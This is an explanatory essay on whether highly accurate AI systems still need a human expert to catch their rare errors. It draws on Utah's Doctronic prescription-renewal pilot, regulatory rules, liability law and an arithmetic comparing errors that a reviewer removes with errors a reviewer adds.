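# Whether highly accurate AI still needs a human expert to catch its rare errors

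## What the expert does, and what a rare error costs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do work that people once took only to a professional. They read medical scans, translate documents, draft legal papers and, in one American state, renew prescriptions. Traditionally, an expert intermediary with domain knowledge has stood between the system and the client, able to correct the output before the client relies on it. The client, such as a patient or a litigant without a lawyer, lacks the knowledge to produce that output. As systems become more accurate, the intermediary finds less to correct, and people disagree about whether the client still needs one. Much of the disagreement concerns residual errors, the errors that remain after every check.

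### A prescription renewal

Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI service called Doctronic. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps. A patient whose blood pressure tablets are running out opens an account, proves her identity and photographs the bottle. The system reads the label, checks that the name matches hers and looks up her prescriptions in Surescripts, a national record of what pharmacies have dispensed. It then confirms the drug and dose with her, asks what the drug is for and whether it still works, and screens for side effects, drug interactions, allergies, new symptoms and recent changes in her health.

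If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, the system sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy, though a physician reviews it first in the pilot's opening phase. Otherwise, the system passes the case to a physician. This handoff is an example of abstention, in which a system declines to answer or hands a case to a person when its confidence is low.

The patient can see that her new bottle holds the same drug at the same dose as the last one, but she has no way to answer the medical question of whether she should still be taking that drug.

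### Four tasks

A doctor who handles the same renewal does four things, which are easy to run together because one person usually does them all.

The doctor turns the patient's problem into a question that medicine can answer. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash while asking for a refill. A clinician considers whether the drug is the cause. When the refill is automated, the system asks the questions and the patient decides what is worth mentioning, so she takes on part of the doctor's task.

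The doctor also checks the answer. In a letter asking the state to suspend the program, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) said a refill calls for a fresh look at the dose, side effects, reasons the patient should not take the drug, new interactions, and whether the treatment still works.

Correcting an error is a further task after noticing it, since a reviewer may sense that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, defining human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening in it. According to the paper, intervening requires the understanding to see that action is needed and the control to carry it out.

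Finally, the doctor is accountable for the result. If the renewal harms the patient, the doctor can be sued for breaching their duty of care and can lose their license.

Different parties can take on these tasks, and in Utah they partly do. The agreement shields a clinician from professional discipline if they serve only as the "named prescriber" on a renewal and never deal with the patient, but the patient can still sue the company. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing that clause. The company has bought malpractice insurance that holds its system to a physician's standard, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. So a company or an insurer might be held responsible for a renewal that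 no doctor has checked.

A clinician can also be responsible for a renewal while barely checking it. According to the memorandum, a covering clinician in ordinary primary care often approves refills from a queue with little individual review. Gaube and colleagues regard this sort of arrangement, in which a person has responsibility without the means to prevent harm, as the most serious failure of badly designed oversight. Anyone arguing for keeping the expert therefore has to specify which of the four tasks the expert is needed for. For instance, the need for someone who can be sued doesn't show that an expert has to review each case.

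### Errors on the page and off it

The value of an expert's check depends on the kind of error. Some errors are visible in the output itself. If a new prescription bottle has another person's name on it, or twice the old dose, the patient can find the mistake by comparing the label with the old one.

Other errors take domain knowledge to see. Kidney function matters when prescribing metformin, a diabetes drug on Doctronic's list. A renewal for a patient whose kidneys have begun to fail looks exactly like a correct one to a layperson. So does a renewal of a common antidepressant for someone who has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. A doctor would notice these errors, but only if they had the laboratory result or the diagnosis.

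That proviso matters most for omissions, when the system didn't ask a necessary question or lacked necessary information. The Utah memorandum notes that a pharmacy record may show a prescription as active after another doctor has stopped the drug, and that a patient may not volunteer a recent pregnancy. The American College of Physicians adds that a clinician may discover a worsening condition while handling a refill request. A system that only decides whether to renew the drug can get that decision right and still miss the worsening condition.

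An expert who reads only the finished output is poorly placed to catch omissions. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more broadly that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch errors made by AI agents, systems that carry out many steps with some autonomy. They add that long-form text and code often have no single correct answer to check against. In such cases, someone who knows the field has to decide what counts as an error.

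### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Whether 99.9% accuracy is good enough depends first on how many cases a system handles. Doctronic's system completed fewer than 600 renewals out of 2,317 requests between January and September 2026, according to state data that Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites from the Utah broadcaster KUER. At an error rate of 0.1%, 600 renewals would most likely include no errors. Knowable Magazine puts the average human error rate in reading diagnostic images at 3% to 5%, or about 40 million errors a year worldwide, which implies roughly a billion readings. A system with an error rate of 0.1% would still get about a million of them wrong, affecting many patients, though far fewer than human errors do now.

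Errors also differ in severity. Doctronic's list of about 190 medicines includes both hay fever tablets and apixaban, a blood thinner, and an accuracy figure counts a wrong renewal of either as one error. The state's advisory memorandum did distinguish between drugs, calling for questions about bleeding before every apixaban refill and for the removal of flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list. Wrong refusals can also do harm. The same memorandum cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the company's own analyses placed the cases in which its system and supervising clinicians disagreed between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". These findings are somewhat reassuring, but they come from the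 company and cover only the first few months.

An average error rate also doesn't show where the errors fall. Nina Kottler, a radiologist who oversees clinical AI at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, gave Knowable Magazine the example of an imaging tool that errs on 30% of scans if the patient moved in the scanner. Clustering matters even when the average error rate is very low. If a system gets one answer in 1,000 wrong, and all the errors fall on the one patient in 200 who has a particular kidney disease, it is wrong one time in five for those patients. If its makers know about the cluster, they can have the system abstain on such cases, and the remaining answers will be safer than the average suggests. If nobody has identified the cluster, a patient with the disease sees the same 99.9% accuracy figure as everyone else and wrongly concludes that the system is that accurate for them.

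### How near "near-perfect" is

Most current figures for professional work are below 99.9%, and they tend to measure agreement with experts rather than correctness. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that over the first five months of the Utah program, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed those cases. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, which leaves about 30 in every 1,000 that neither endorsed.

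Neither number is an error rate. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered, so they could miss something the interview had left out. But a request for a blood test does not show that the renewal was wrong. According to slides from the State of Utah, the reviewers agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with one another, so a good part of the 9% may be ordinary disagreement among doctors.

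Doctronic's best-known figure comes from an earlier comparison on a different task. In 500 urgent-care consultations, its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in all but four cases (99.2%), while its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. The worked example below assumes an error rate of 0.1%, which is an eighth of the treatment-plan mismatch rate in that comparison and a thirtieth of the low end of the human error range for diagnostic images.

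### The error rate after review

Whether adding a reviewer to an accurate system helps depends on the system's error rate, e; the detection rate, d, which is the share of the system's wrong answers that the reviewer notices and corrects; and the false-correction rate, f, which is the share of right answers that the reviewer changes into wrong ones. Gaube and colleagues cite research on overseers missing inaccurate outputs and introducing inaccuracies of their own.

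Of all the answers, a share e starts out wrong. The reviewer repairs a fraction d of these, so e(1 − d) stay wrong. A share 1 − e starts out right, and the reviewer spoils a fraction f of these, which adds (1 − e)f. The error rate after review is therefore

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

Without review the rate is e. Subtracting one from the other shows that review lowers the number of errors only if

e × d > (1 − e) × f.

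The left side is the errors the reviewer removes, and the right side is the errors the reviewer adds. When e is small, nearly every answer is right, so the reviewer has far more chances to add an error than to remove one.

The table shows an example of this with 100,000 answers and a reviewer who catches 60% of errors. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any study.

| System's error rate (e) | False-correction rate (f) | Wrong before review | Errors the reviewer misses | Right answers the reviewer spoils | Wrong after review |
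|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 5,000 | 2,000 | 95 | about 2,095 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 100 | 40 | about 100 | about 140 |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 100 | 40 | about 20 | about 60 |

A reviewer who wrongly changes one right answer in 1,000 is very useful when the system errs 5% of the time, but adds more errors than they remove when it errs 0.1% of the time. With the better system, the reviewer breaks even at a false-correction rate of about 0.06%, or roughly one right answer in 1,700. Even if the reviewer in the middle row caught all 100 errors, spoiling one right answer in 1,000 would leave about as many errors as there were at the start.

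The Utah data offer a rough hint about f. The first physician held up 9% of the recommended renewals, and the gap between 91% and 97% implies that a second physician thought about two-thirds of those holds were unnecessary. That is about six holds per 100 recommendations, far above any rate in the table. These holds can't fairly be called false corrections, because a hold is a delay and not necessarily a wrong answer, and the second physician may have been mistaken. But they suggest that careful reviewers intervene much more often than one time in 1,700.

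The formula counts all errors equally, but some do more harm than others. In the middle row, review removes 60 errors and adds about 100. It would still reduce harm if the average error removed were more than about 1.7 times as harmful as the average error added. That could easily be true for blood thinners, where the reviewer might stop a dangerous renewal but needlessly refuse some others, though it probably wouldn't be true for hay fever tablets.

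The reviewer's detection rate, d, also depends on the system being checked. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, described to Knowable Magazine a hypothetical tool that finds 95% of the nodules on a lung scan, while radiologists find 90%. If the two miss nodules independently, the radiologist will find 90% of those the tool missed, but if both miss the same faint ones, the radiologist may find none. Correlated errors, which a system and its checker tend to make on the same cases, lower d however skilled the checker is. The detection rate may also fall as the system improves, because people scrutinize a reliable machine less than they should (automation bias) and miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect).

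People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about which values to put into it and what else the expert is for. Some, including the Utah Medical Licensing Board, would keep the expert. They hold that a qualified person must judge each case because clients cannot see the errors that matter most. Others would withdraw the expert once a system errs less than the professional does, because they think review then costs more than it saves. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz already calls his system "infinitely safer than a human doctor". A third group would replace the expert with checks that a non-expert can operate, and holds that a client can safely rely on an answer that passes them.

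## The view that an expert must remain

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's program immediately, but the state kept it running. The board's members, all physicians or physician assistants, wrote that they had learned of the program only after it launched. They cited no prescription renewal that had gone wrong, but warned that if nobody with medical training looks at a refill, patients "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years".

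The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of American doctors, takes a similar position. Awesome Capital (2026) recounts that at the AMA's June 2026 meeting, the Mississippi physician Avani Patel urged it to affirm that "the practice of medicine must remain under physician oversight". Doctors have an income to protect, so it matters that some outsiders agree with them. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, also asked Utah to suspend the program. In Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Artificial Intelligence and Drug Prescribing* (2026), it argued that state medical boards, not commerce departments, should decide how clinics may use AI.

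Some of these critics' demands would not require an expert to check the system's output before it reaches the client. In 2025 the AMA called clinical experts "uniquely qualified" to say which medical uses a tool suits, and the Utah board wanted medical professionals to review such proposals in advance. A committee of doctors could do that once and then let the system run without them. The board also claimed that every refill needs a clinician's reassessment, which would have to be justified by reasons that apply to each refill.

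### Errors that look like good work

Lawyers have encountered both visible and invisible AI errors. When a tool invents a court case, anyone who looks it up will find that it doesn't exist. David Howorth of Avvoka, a contract software company, is more worried about "a real, plausible clause that is simply wrong", as Joanna Goodman reported in the *Law Gazette* in 2026. Such a clause reads like competent drafting but doesn't suit the deal.

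Alex Smith of iManage, another legal software company, told Goodman that courts tend to expose invented cases because each side has a reason to attack the other's papers. Nobody is attacking a contract when the parties sign it, so a mistake goes unnoticed until a dispute, perhaps years later, when the client can no longer fix it cheaply. A patient on the wrong dose may not notice the error either, since she may mistake the drug's slow harm for her illness getting worse.

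Doctors seem to object to patients using AI when a task calls for clinical judgment. In the AMA's physician survey, *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026), respondents generally supported patients using AI for general questions about health and medication, but nearly half strongly opposed patients using it to interpret radiology or pathology results. The survey shows what doctors believe, but it doesn't show how often patients come to harm.

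Rare cases are often also serious. Sara Gerke, Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen, two legal scholars and a physician, made this argument about Utah's AI prescription renewal pilot in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2026. In the passages that Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah* reproduces, they call autonomous renewal inappropriate for drugs whose dose needs frequent adjustment and for patients whose condition could change quickly. Such patients need a physician to detect early signs of toxic effects, advancing disease or changing organ function.

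Most prescription renewals are uneventful because most patients are about as well as they were last time. The danger lies with the few patients whose health has changed, because that change is what makes the old prescription unsafe. A system that approved every request without asking any questions would be right about all the stable patients and fail only on those the check is meant to protect.

This argument doesn't justify everything the licensing board asked for. Gerke and her co-authors accept that autonomous renewal "may offer benefits in narrowly defined clinical contexts", according to the University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah’s first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions*. Their case for a doctor's review is strong when a drug's dose depends on kidney function but weak for a hay fever tablet. Gerke sounded less willing to make exceptions in the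 Illinois News Bureau's *Paper*, where she said that "people's health changes all the time, and clinicians need to be in the loop".

### Facts that never reach the system

A doctor who has treated a patient for ten years may know that she drinks more than she admits, that she lives alone, or that she sounded breathless on the phone last week. None of this appears in a pharmacy record, and she may not think to mention it. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* quotes John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, appealing to this kind of knowledge when he said that care should be "guided by a physician who understands their individual needs".

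The patient may also have a reason to mislead. Becker's Hospital Review reports a concern that people with substance use disorders could manipulate an automated system to get drugs. The Utah program excludes pain medicines and drugs for attention deficit disorder, which reduces the need for a doctor to catch this kind of deception.

Refills also give doctors a chance to learn about their patients' health. An expiring prescription brings the patient in for a visit, where the physician can check on other health problems, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a Stanford policy analysis. If renewal becomes automatic, the patient loses one of her reasons to see a doctor. Gerke and her co-authors add that refills with no end date may remove the conversations in which a doctor would take a patient off drugs she no longer needs.

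The strength of this argument depends on which doctor reviews the refill. The patient's own physician has the extra facts, while a covering clinician clearing a queue of refills may see little more than the record. Developers could also give the system laboratory results and clinic notes, which would supply some of what it lacks. Requiring an appointment can also do harm, because a patient who can't get one may run out of tablets. Gerke and her co-authors acknowledge that automated refill programs have helped more patients keep taking drugs for blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. A system could renew a drug for a year, say, and then require a visit, which would keep the benefits of both automated refills and appointments.

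Some of what a doctor knows is about the patient's wishes more than her body. One patient will accept dizziness to lower her risk of a stroke and another won't, and no guideline can settle which is right. Under a framework the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published in August 2026, physicians remain responsible for decisions that reflect a patient's goals. But the two organizations also wrote that "the objective is not to preserve every task physicians perform today", according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. A doctor could discuss those goals with the patient once a year and leave the renewals in between to software.

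### One flaw, many clients

A doctor with a mistaken belief about a drug puts her own patients at risk, but a colleague or pharmacist who learned the subject elsewhere may correct her. An AI system with the same mistaken belief makes the same error with every patient it applies to.

Suppose that 1,000 doctors each have 100 patients on a certain drug, and that each doctor has a 1% chance of holding a dangerous misconception about it. About ten doctors will hold it, and about 1,000 patients will be at risk. Now suppose that one system handles all 100,000 patients and has the same 1% chance of containing the flaw. The expected number of patients at risk is still 1,000. But there is a 99% chance that the flaw affects nobody and a 1% chance that it affects all 100,000. (These figures are invented.)

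An update can suddenly introduce such a flaw. TechTarget reported that, under policies the AMA adopted in June 2026, it will press for audits of clinical AI tools after significant changes to the model, its training data or clinical guidelines. When many experts review individual cases, one of them may also notice an odd pattern early and report it.

However, a repeated flaw is easier to find than a scattered one. An auditor who checks a sample of cases will probably find it, unless it affects only a few unusual patients. The developer can then correct it for everyone at once, which nobody can do with the misconceptions of 1,000 doctors. So this argument supports regular expert audits more than expert review of every case.

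### Rules that require an expert

Legislators, regulators and professional bodies have written parts of this view into rules. The rules differ in whether a more accurate system would need less review.

The clearest example is a rule on machine translation. *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (eCFR, 45 CFR 92.201) requires hospitals and other health programs that take federal money to have a qualified human translator review machine translations when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Instructions for taking a blood thinner would clearly need this review.

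This duty depends on the text, not the quality of the machine, so a system that makes one error in 10,000 pages needs the same review as one that errs on every page. The Department of Health and Human Services defended an earlier version of the rule by warning that machine translation "may produce highly unreliable translations for certain languages and written content", according to Slator, a language-industry news site. That reason weakens as systems improve, but the duty stays the same. A federal court struck down other parts of the same regulation in October 2025. The ruling covered only the provisions on gender identity, according to LeadingAge, an association of providers of care for older people, and the translation requirement was still in the federal code in July 2026.

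In American law, whether software that makes recommendations to health care professionals is regulated as a medical device depends partly on whether the professional can check it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some of this software. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when diagnosing or treating a patient. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asked developers to explain the software's inputs, its logic and the evidence behind it. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its guidance for software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, but the condition in the statute remains.

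Software that gives the same recommendation to a patient gets no such exemption, although the FDA leaves many low-risk products alone. Congress in effect assumed that professionals can spot errors that patients can't. Gerke and her co-authors think Doctronic's system "should probably be considered a device", in which case it would normally need FDA review before launch. The agency has not commented publicly on the pilot, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

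The FDA may be moving toward a different test. In August 2026 it published a nonbinding discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The paper proposes examining these devices much as medical schools examine students, comparing them with average clinicians and monitoring them after launch, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). It also proposes sorting devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported this approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Under such a scheme, a device that works without a clinician would presumably need stronger evidence, and might then be allowed.

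An older federal provision concerns only the prescriber's legal status. A pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". Gerke told the Illinois News Bureau that the plain meaning of this phrase is a licensed human, so Utah's program might be breaking federal law. Utah and Doctronic reply that states regulate the practice of medicine. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI systems prescribe under certain conditions, but it has not left committee, according to Penn LDI.

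The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, is the main text for American lawyers. It tells them to verify generative AI output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has checked a tool's summaries against a sample of the contracts, and found them accurate, may not need to read every contract in the set. Unlike the translation rule, the opinion allows less review when there is evidence of accuracy. But lawyers may not let a tool advise clients or negotiate their claims on its own. The opinion is advisory, and state authorities set the binding rules.

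People who have a duty to check an AI's output sometimes fail to do so. In 2026 an English judge queried a citation that a junior lawyer at Pinsent Masons had taken from an AI tool, and the lawyer replied with an explanation from the tool that was also inaccurate. Goodman reports that the tool had repeatedly reminded the lawyer to verify its citations. By June, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed 1,598 court decisions worldwide involving material invented by AI, though some of these concern people who had no lawyer.

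Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. The oversight must match the system's risks and autonomy. The article does not require anyone to review each output, except in some biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match. The article was due to apply from August 2026. A law that took effect in July postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

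The AMA's own position also allows oversight to loosen. In its October 2026 framework for AI that performs clinical functions, the AMA holds that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence" and that oversight can change as the evidence does, according to Kallur in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. That is hard to reconcile with requiring a physician to reassess every refill forever.

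### Catching errors and answering for them

These rules conflate two reasons for wanting an expert. The first is that the expert may catch an error, which requires skill, time and the relevant facts. The second is that someone must be held responsible for the errors that get through, and that person needs to have money or a license to lose.

| Rule | The expert's part | Who mainly answers for a missed error |
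|---|---|---|
| US translation rule | Reviews machine translation of critical text | The hospital or other health program |
| US software exemption | Can review the basis of a recommendation | The clinician |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Verifies output as the tool and task require | The lawyer |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Can override or stop the system | The companies that supply and use it |

In the second and third rows, the same person checks the work and answers for it. One person need not do both, since a hospital answers for a translation that somebody else checked. If a reviewer never found an error, there would be no reason to keep her to catch errors, but the reason to keep her to answer for the work would remain.

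Under American product liability law, an expert's presence can change whom a manufacturer must warn and who is liable for harm. Ordinarily, a manufacturer must warn the people who use its product about its dangers. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which most states follow, the maker of a prescription drug meets this duty by adequately warning the doctor. The doctor then weighs the drug's risks against the patient's needs and tells the patient what she should know. If the warning was adequate and the doctor ignored it, the patient's claim is against the doctor.

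The doctrine assumes that a doctor actually exercises judgment. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a nurse at a public clinic had given a baby a polio vaccine without a doctor assessing the child. A federal appeals court held that the manufacturer, which had reason to expect this, could not rely on a warning to doctors and had to make sure the warning reached the family.

An autonomous renewal resembles that clinic, so a drug company might have to warn the patient directly, though it could reply that it had already warned the doctor who first prescribed the drug. Whether the doctrine extends to software is unsettled. If courts extended it, the AI system's maker could send every output through a doctor and argue that it only had to warn the doctor about the system's limits. It would then have a financial reason to keep a doctor in the process even if that doctor never caught an error.

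In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame even if they had little control over the failure. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because of an indicator light that showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Investigators at first put much of the blame on the operators.

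A doctor who has seconds to approve each item in a long queue could end up in the same position. The patient would have someone to sue but little protection from errors, and the company would have less reason to fix its system. Elish's argument shows that a reviewer's legal responsibility is poor evidence that the reviewer can prevent harm, though it doesn't show that reviewers are useless.

Physicians are alert to this risk. In the AMA survey, doctors ranked clear liability rules highest among the regulatory steps that would make them trust AI. Kallur reports that the October framework would assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. In November the AMA went further and adopted a policy that vendors, manufacturers or distributors, not physicians, should be liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient,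 according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

That policy is consistent with wanting doctors to review AI decisions, because a doctor can look for errors without being liable for those a manufacturer caused. But it weakens the argument that a doctor must stay so that someone can be held responsible. If a vendor can be held responsible for a defective product when a doctor is involved, it can also be held responsible without one.

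Doctronic reportedly has malpractice insurance that holds its system to a physician's standard, which puts this reply into practice. An injured patient could in principle recover as much as she would from a negligent doctor, and perhaps more easily, since she would not have to establish whether the doctor or the software was at fault. An insurer also has its own reasons to care about safety, and it can charge more to cover dangerous drugs, demand audits, or refuse to cover an untested system.

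The insurance may not work as well as a doctor's if many errors share one cause. Insurers can predict the claims against 1,000 doctors fairly well, because the doctors mostly make different mistakes. A flaw in one widely used system could produce thousands of claims at once and exhaust the policy. The company would then have to pay the rest, which a young company might not be able to do. Lawmakers could require higher coverage limits or a reserve fund, as they do for some other hazardous industries, without bringing back a doctor to review each renewal.

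Money also does not replace every sanction. A medical board can stop a careless doctor from practicing, but it has no such power over software, which in the AMA's view cannot be licensed (*Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*). Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic during the pilot, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. The state can still end the agreement, which would stop the system for every patient at once.

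Without a reviewing doctor, therefore, the company can answer for harm only if it is solvent, has adequate insurance and doesn't disclaim liability in its terms of service. Even then, a patient can claim only for an injury that she knows about and can trace to the renewal. If she spends two years on a drug that a doctor would have stopped, and attributes her tiredness to age, she won't make a claim.

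## The view that the expert can be withdrawn once the system errs less

The Utah Medical Licensing Board compared Doctronic's system with a doctor who reassesses every refill. People who would withdraw the expert reply that few patients get such a doctor, and that actual doctors have long queues, sometimes miss things, and may have no free appointment for three weeks. On this view, a system should be allowed to work without a doctor once it makes fewer errors than an actual doctor does, even if it still makes some.

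### The expert's own error rate

In November 2026, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the largest public health insurance programs in the United States, endorsed a version of this argument. It proposed a "better than today" standard for clinical AI, according to National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap*. The proposal is not binding, and CMS wants to start with low-risk uses.

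Suppose doctors wrongly renew 20 prescriptions in 1,000 and a system wrongly renews 10. Keeping the doctors means accepting ten more wrong renewals per 1,000, and those patients are no better off because a human made the mistake. Medical boards don't ask new doctors to prove that they never err, so it seems odd to ask this of software.

When a system is nearly always right, a doctor who reviews its work can introduce more errors than she corrects. Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, sees a related problem in radiology. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," he said in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

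But a reviewer who errs more often than the system can still help if she catches some of its errors and leaves its right answers alone. The case for withdrawing her therefore requires the system alone to do better than the system and the expert together, as well as better than the expert alone. CMS cites a study in which a Microsoft tool correctly diagnosed 85.5% of difficult cases and practicing physicians about 20%. That comparison doesn't show how well physicians would do with the tool. It also understates what physicians can normally do, because those in the study worked without colleagues or reference books.

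Estimates of the human error rate vary widely even for a single task. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller et al., 2023) compared routine radiology reports from four Danish hospitals with the judgments of specialists who reread the X-rays. The reports had missed 39 of 597 critical abnormalities, or about 2.6% of all the X-rays with usable reports. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool et al., 2024) used software to search 25,104 Dutch X-rays for findings that radiologists had missed, and confirmed clinically relevant misses in 35, or 0.14%.

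The Dutch figure is probably too low, because it counts only misses that the software flagged, and a radiologist employed by the vendor spent an average of three seconds on each flag. The Danish patients were also unusually ill, with critical abnormalities on 40% of their X-rays. A system that missed something important on 1% of X-rays would look better than the Danish radiologists and much worse than the Dutch ones.

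The errors may also differ in severity. In a later study by Plesner, researchers set an AI tool to catch about the same share of significant abnormalities as radiology reports did. The tool missed more of the critical ones than the reports did, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*. Plesner thought this was probably because radiologists take the patient's clinical situation into account. So a system could make slightly fewer errors than radiologists and still do more harm.

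### When the alternative is no expert

Requiring an expert can also leave some people without help. About half of American counties have no practicing cardiologist, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine*. Refill requests make up about 80% of prescription activity, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Utah makes history*, so automating them could free a lot of doctors' time for other patients.

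If a woman's blood pressure tablets run out on Friday, her clinic has no appointment for three weeks, and the law requires a doctor to approve her renewal, she goes three weeks without tablets. She would benefit from a system that could approve the renewal, even one that errs more than a doctor, as long as using it is better than going without.

This makes the access argument powerful, but it also limits whom the argument covers. Suppose that 1,000 patients need renewals, and 100 of them can't reach a doctor before their tablets run out. Doctors wrongly renew 1% of prescriptions, and the system wrongly renews 3%. Count each gap in treatment as one unit of harm and each wrong renewal as ten. (These figures are invented.)

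| Who uses the system | Wrong renewals | Patients left without tablets | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 | 100 | 190 |
| Only the 100 who can't reach a doctor | 12 | 0 | 120 |
| All 1,000 patients | 30 | 0 | 300 |

Offering the system only to the 100 patients without a doctor reduces harm by more than a third. Offering it to everyone increases harm by more than half, because 900 patients switch from a doctor to a system that errs three times as often. The access argument assumes that the people who use the system would otherwise have had no expert, and when a system errs more than doctors do, its benefits depend on that assumption.

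The assumption is only partly true of Doctronic's users. Each has already seen someone who prescribed the drug, and Utah requires them to see a physician at regular intervals. Some could get a renewal from their own doctor but prefer to pay Doctronic's $4 fee. Others could ask a pharmacist for an emergency supply, which many states allow.

On the other hand, some patients already use AI without a doctor. KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026) reports a 2026 poll in which 27% of American adults said they had used AI for questions about their physical health. If Utah closed Doctronic's program, some of its users might ask an ordinary chatbot whether to keep taking their tablets. The chatbot would have no pharmacy record to consult and no physician to refer them to.

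### Who wants to withdraw the expert

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz says that its system performs more checks than a typical physician visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review. That is plausible, since software can ask every question every time, but asking more questions doesn't guarantee fewer errors. He and his co-founder, Matt Pavelle, are also trying to expand their business. They have raised $65 million over the past year and have discussed similar programs with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri.

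Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy takes a more cautious position. Its joint reply to the medical board, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), describes a gradual withdrawal. In the first phase, a physician approves every renewal in advance. If that goes well, clinicians will review renewals soon after the system issues them, and eventually they will check only a random sample. The office's stated reason for not suspending the pilot was that a physician reviews every refill, so it didn't have to defend the later phases, which were the board's main worry.

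The state also told the board that it had no interest in any company's financial outcomes, but one of its aims was to help companies. Margaret Busse, who heads the commerce department, called the program "a pathway to innovation for entrepreneurs", according to Straight Arrow News.

Several federal officials go further. Amy Gleason, an adviser to the health secretary, became enthusiastic about AI after ChatGPT read her daughter's medical records and suggested a different illness from the one doctors had diagnosed. That got her daughter into a clinical trial. Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, said officials were discussing AI agents for "every beneficiary" by the end of 2026, citing the shortage of rural doctors. The FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

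Some of the lobbying comes from people who would profit. The investor Joe Lonsdale funds the Cicero Institute, which is promoting a bill to let states run pilots like Utah's. He is also a main funder of Certuma, whose founder wants it to offer the first AI physician with FDA approval to work independently. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told the Washington Post, in the article reprinted by The Spokesman-Review, that the administration has "very close ties to an enormous amount of wealth". These interests are a good reason to want someone other than the company to measure the error rates, though they don't make the rates wrong.

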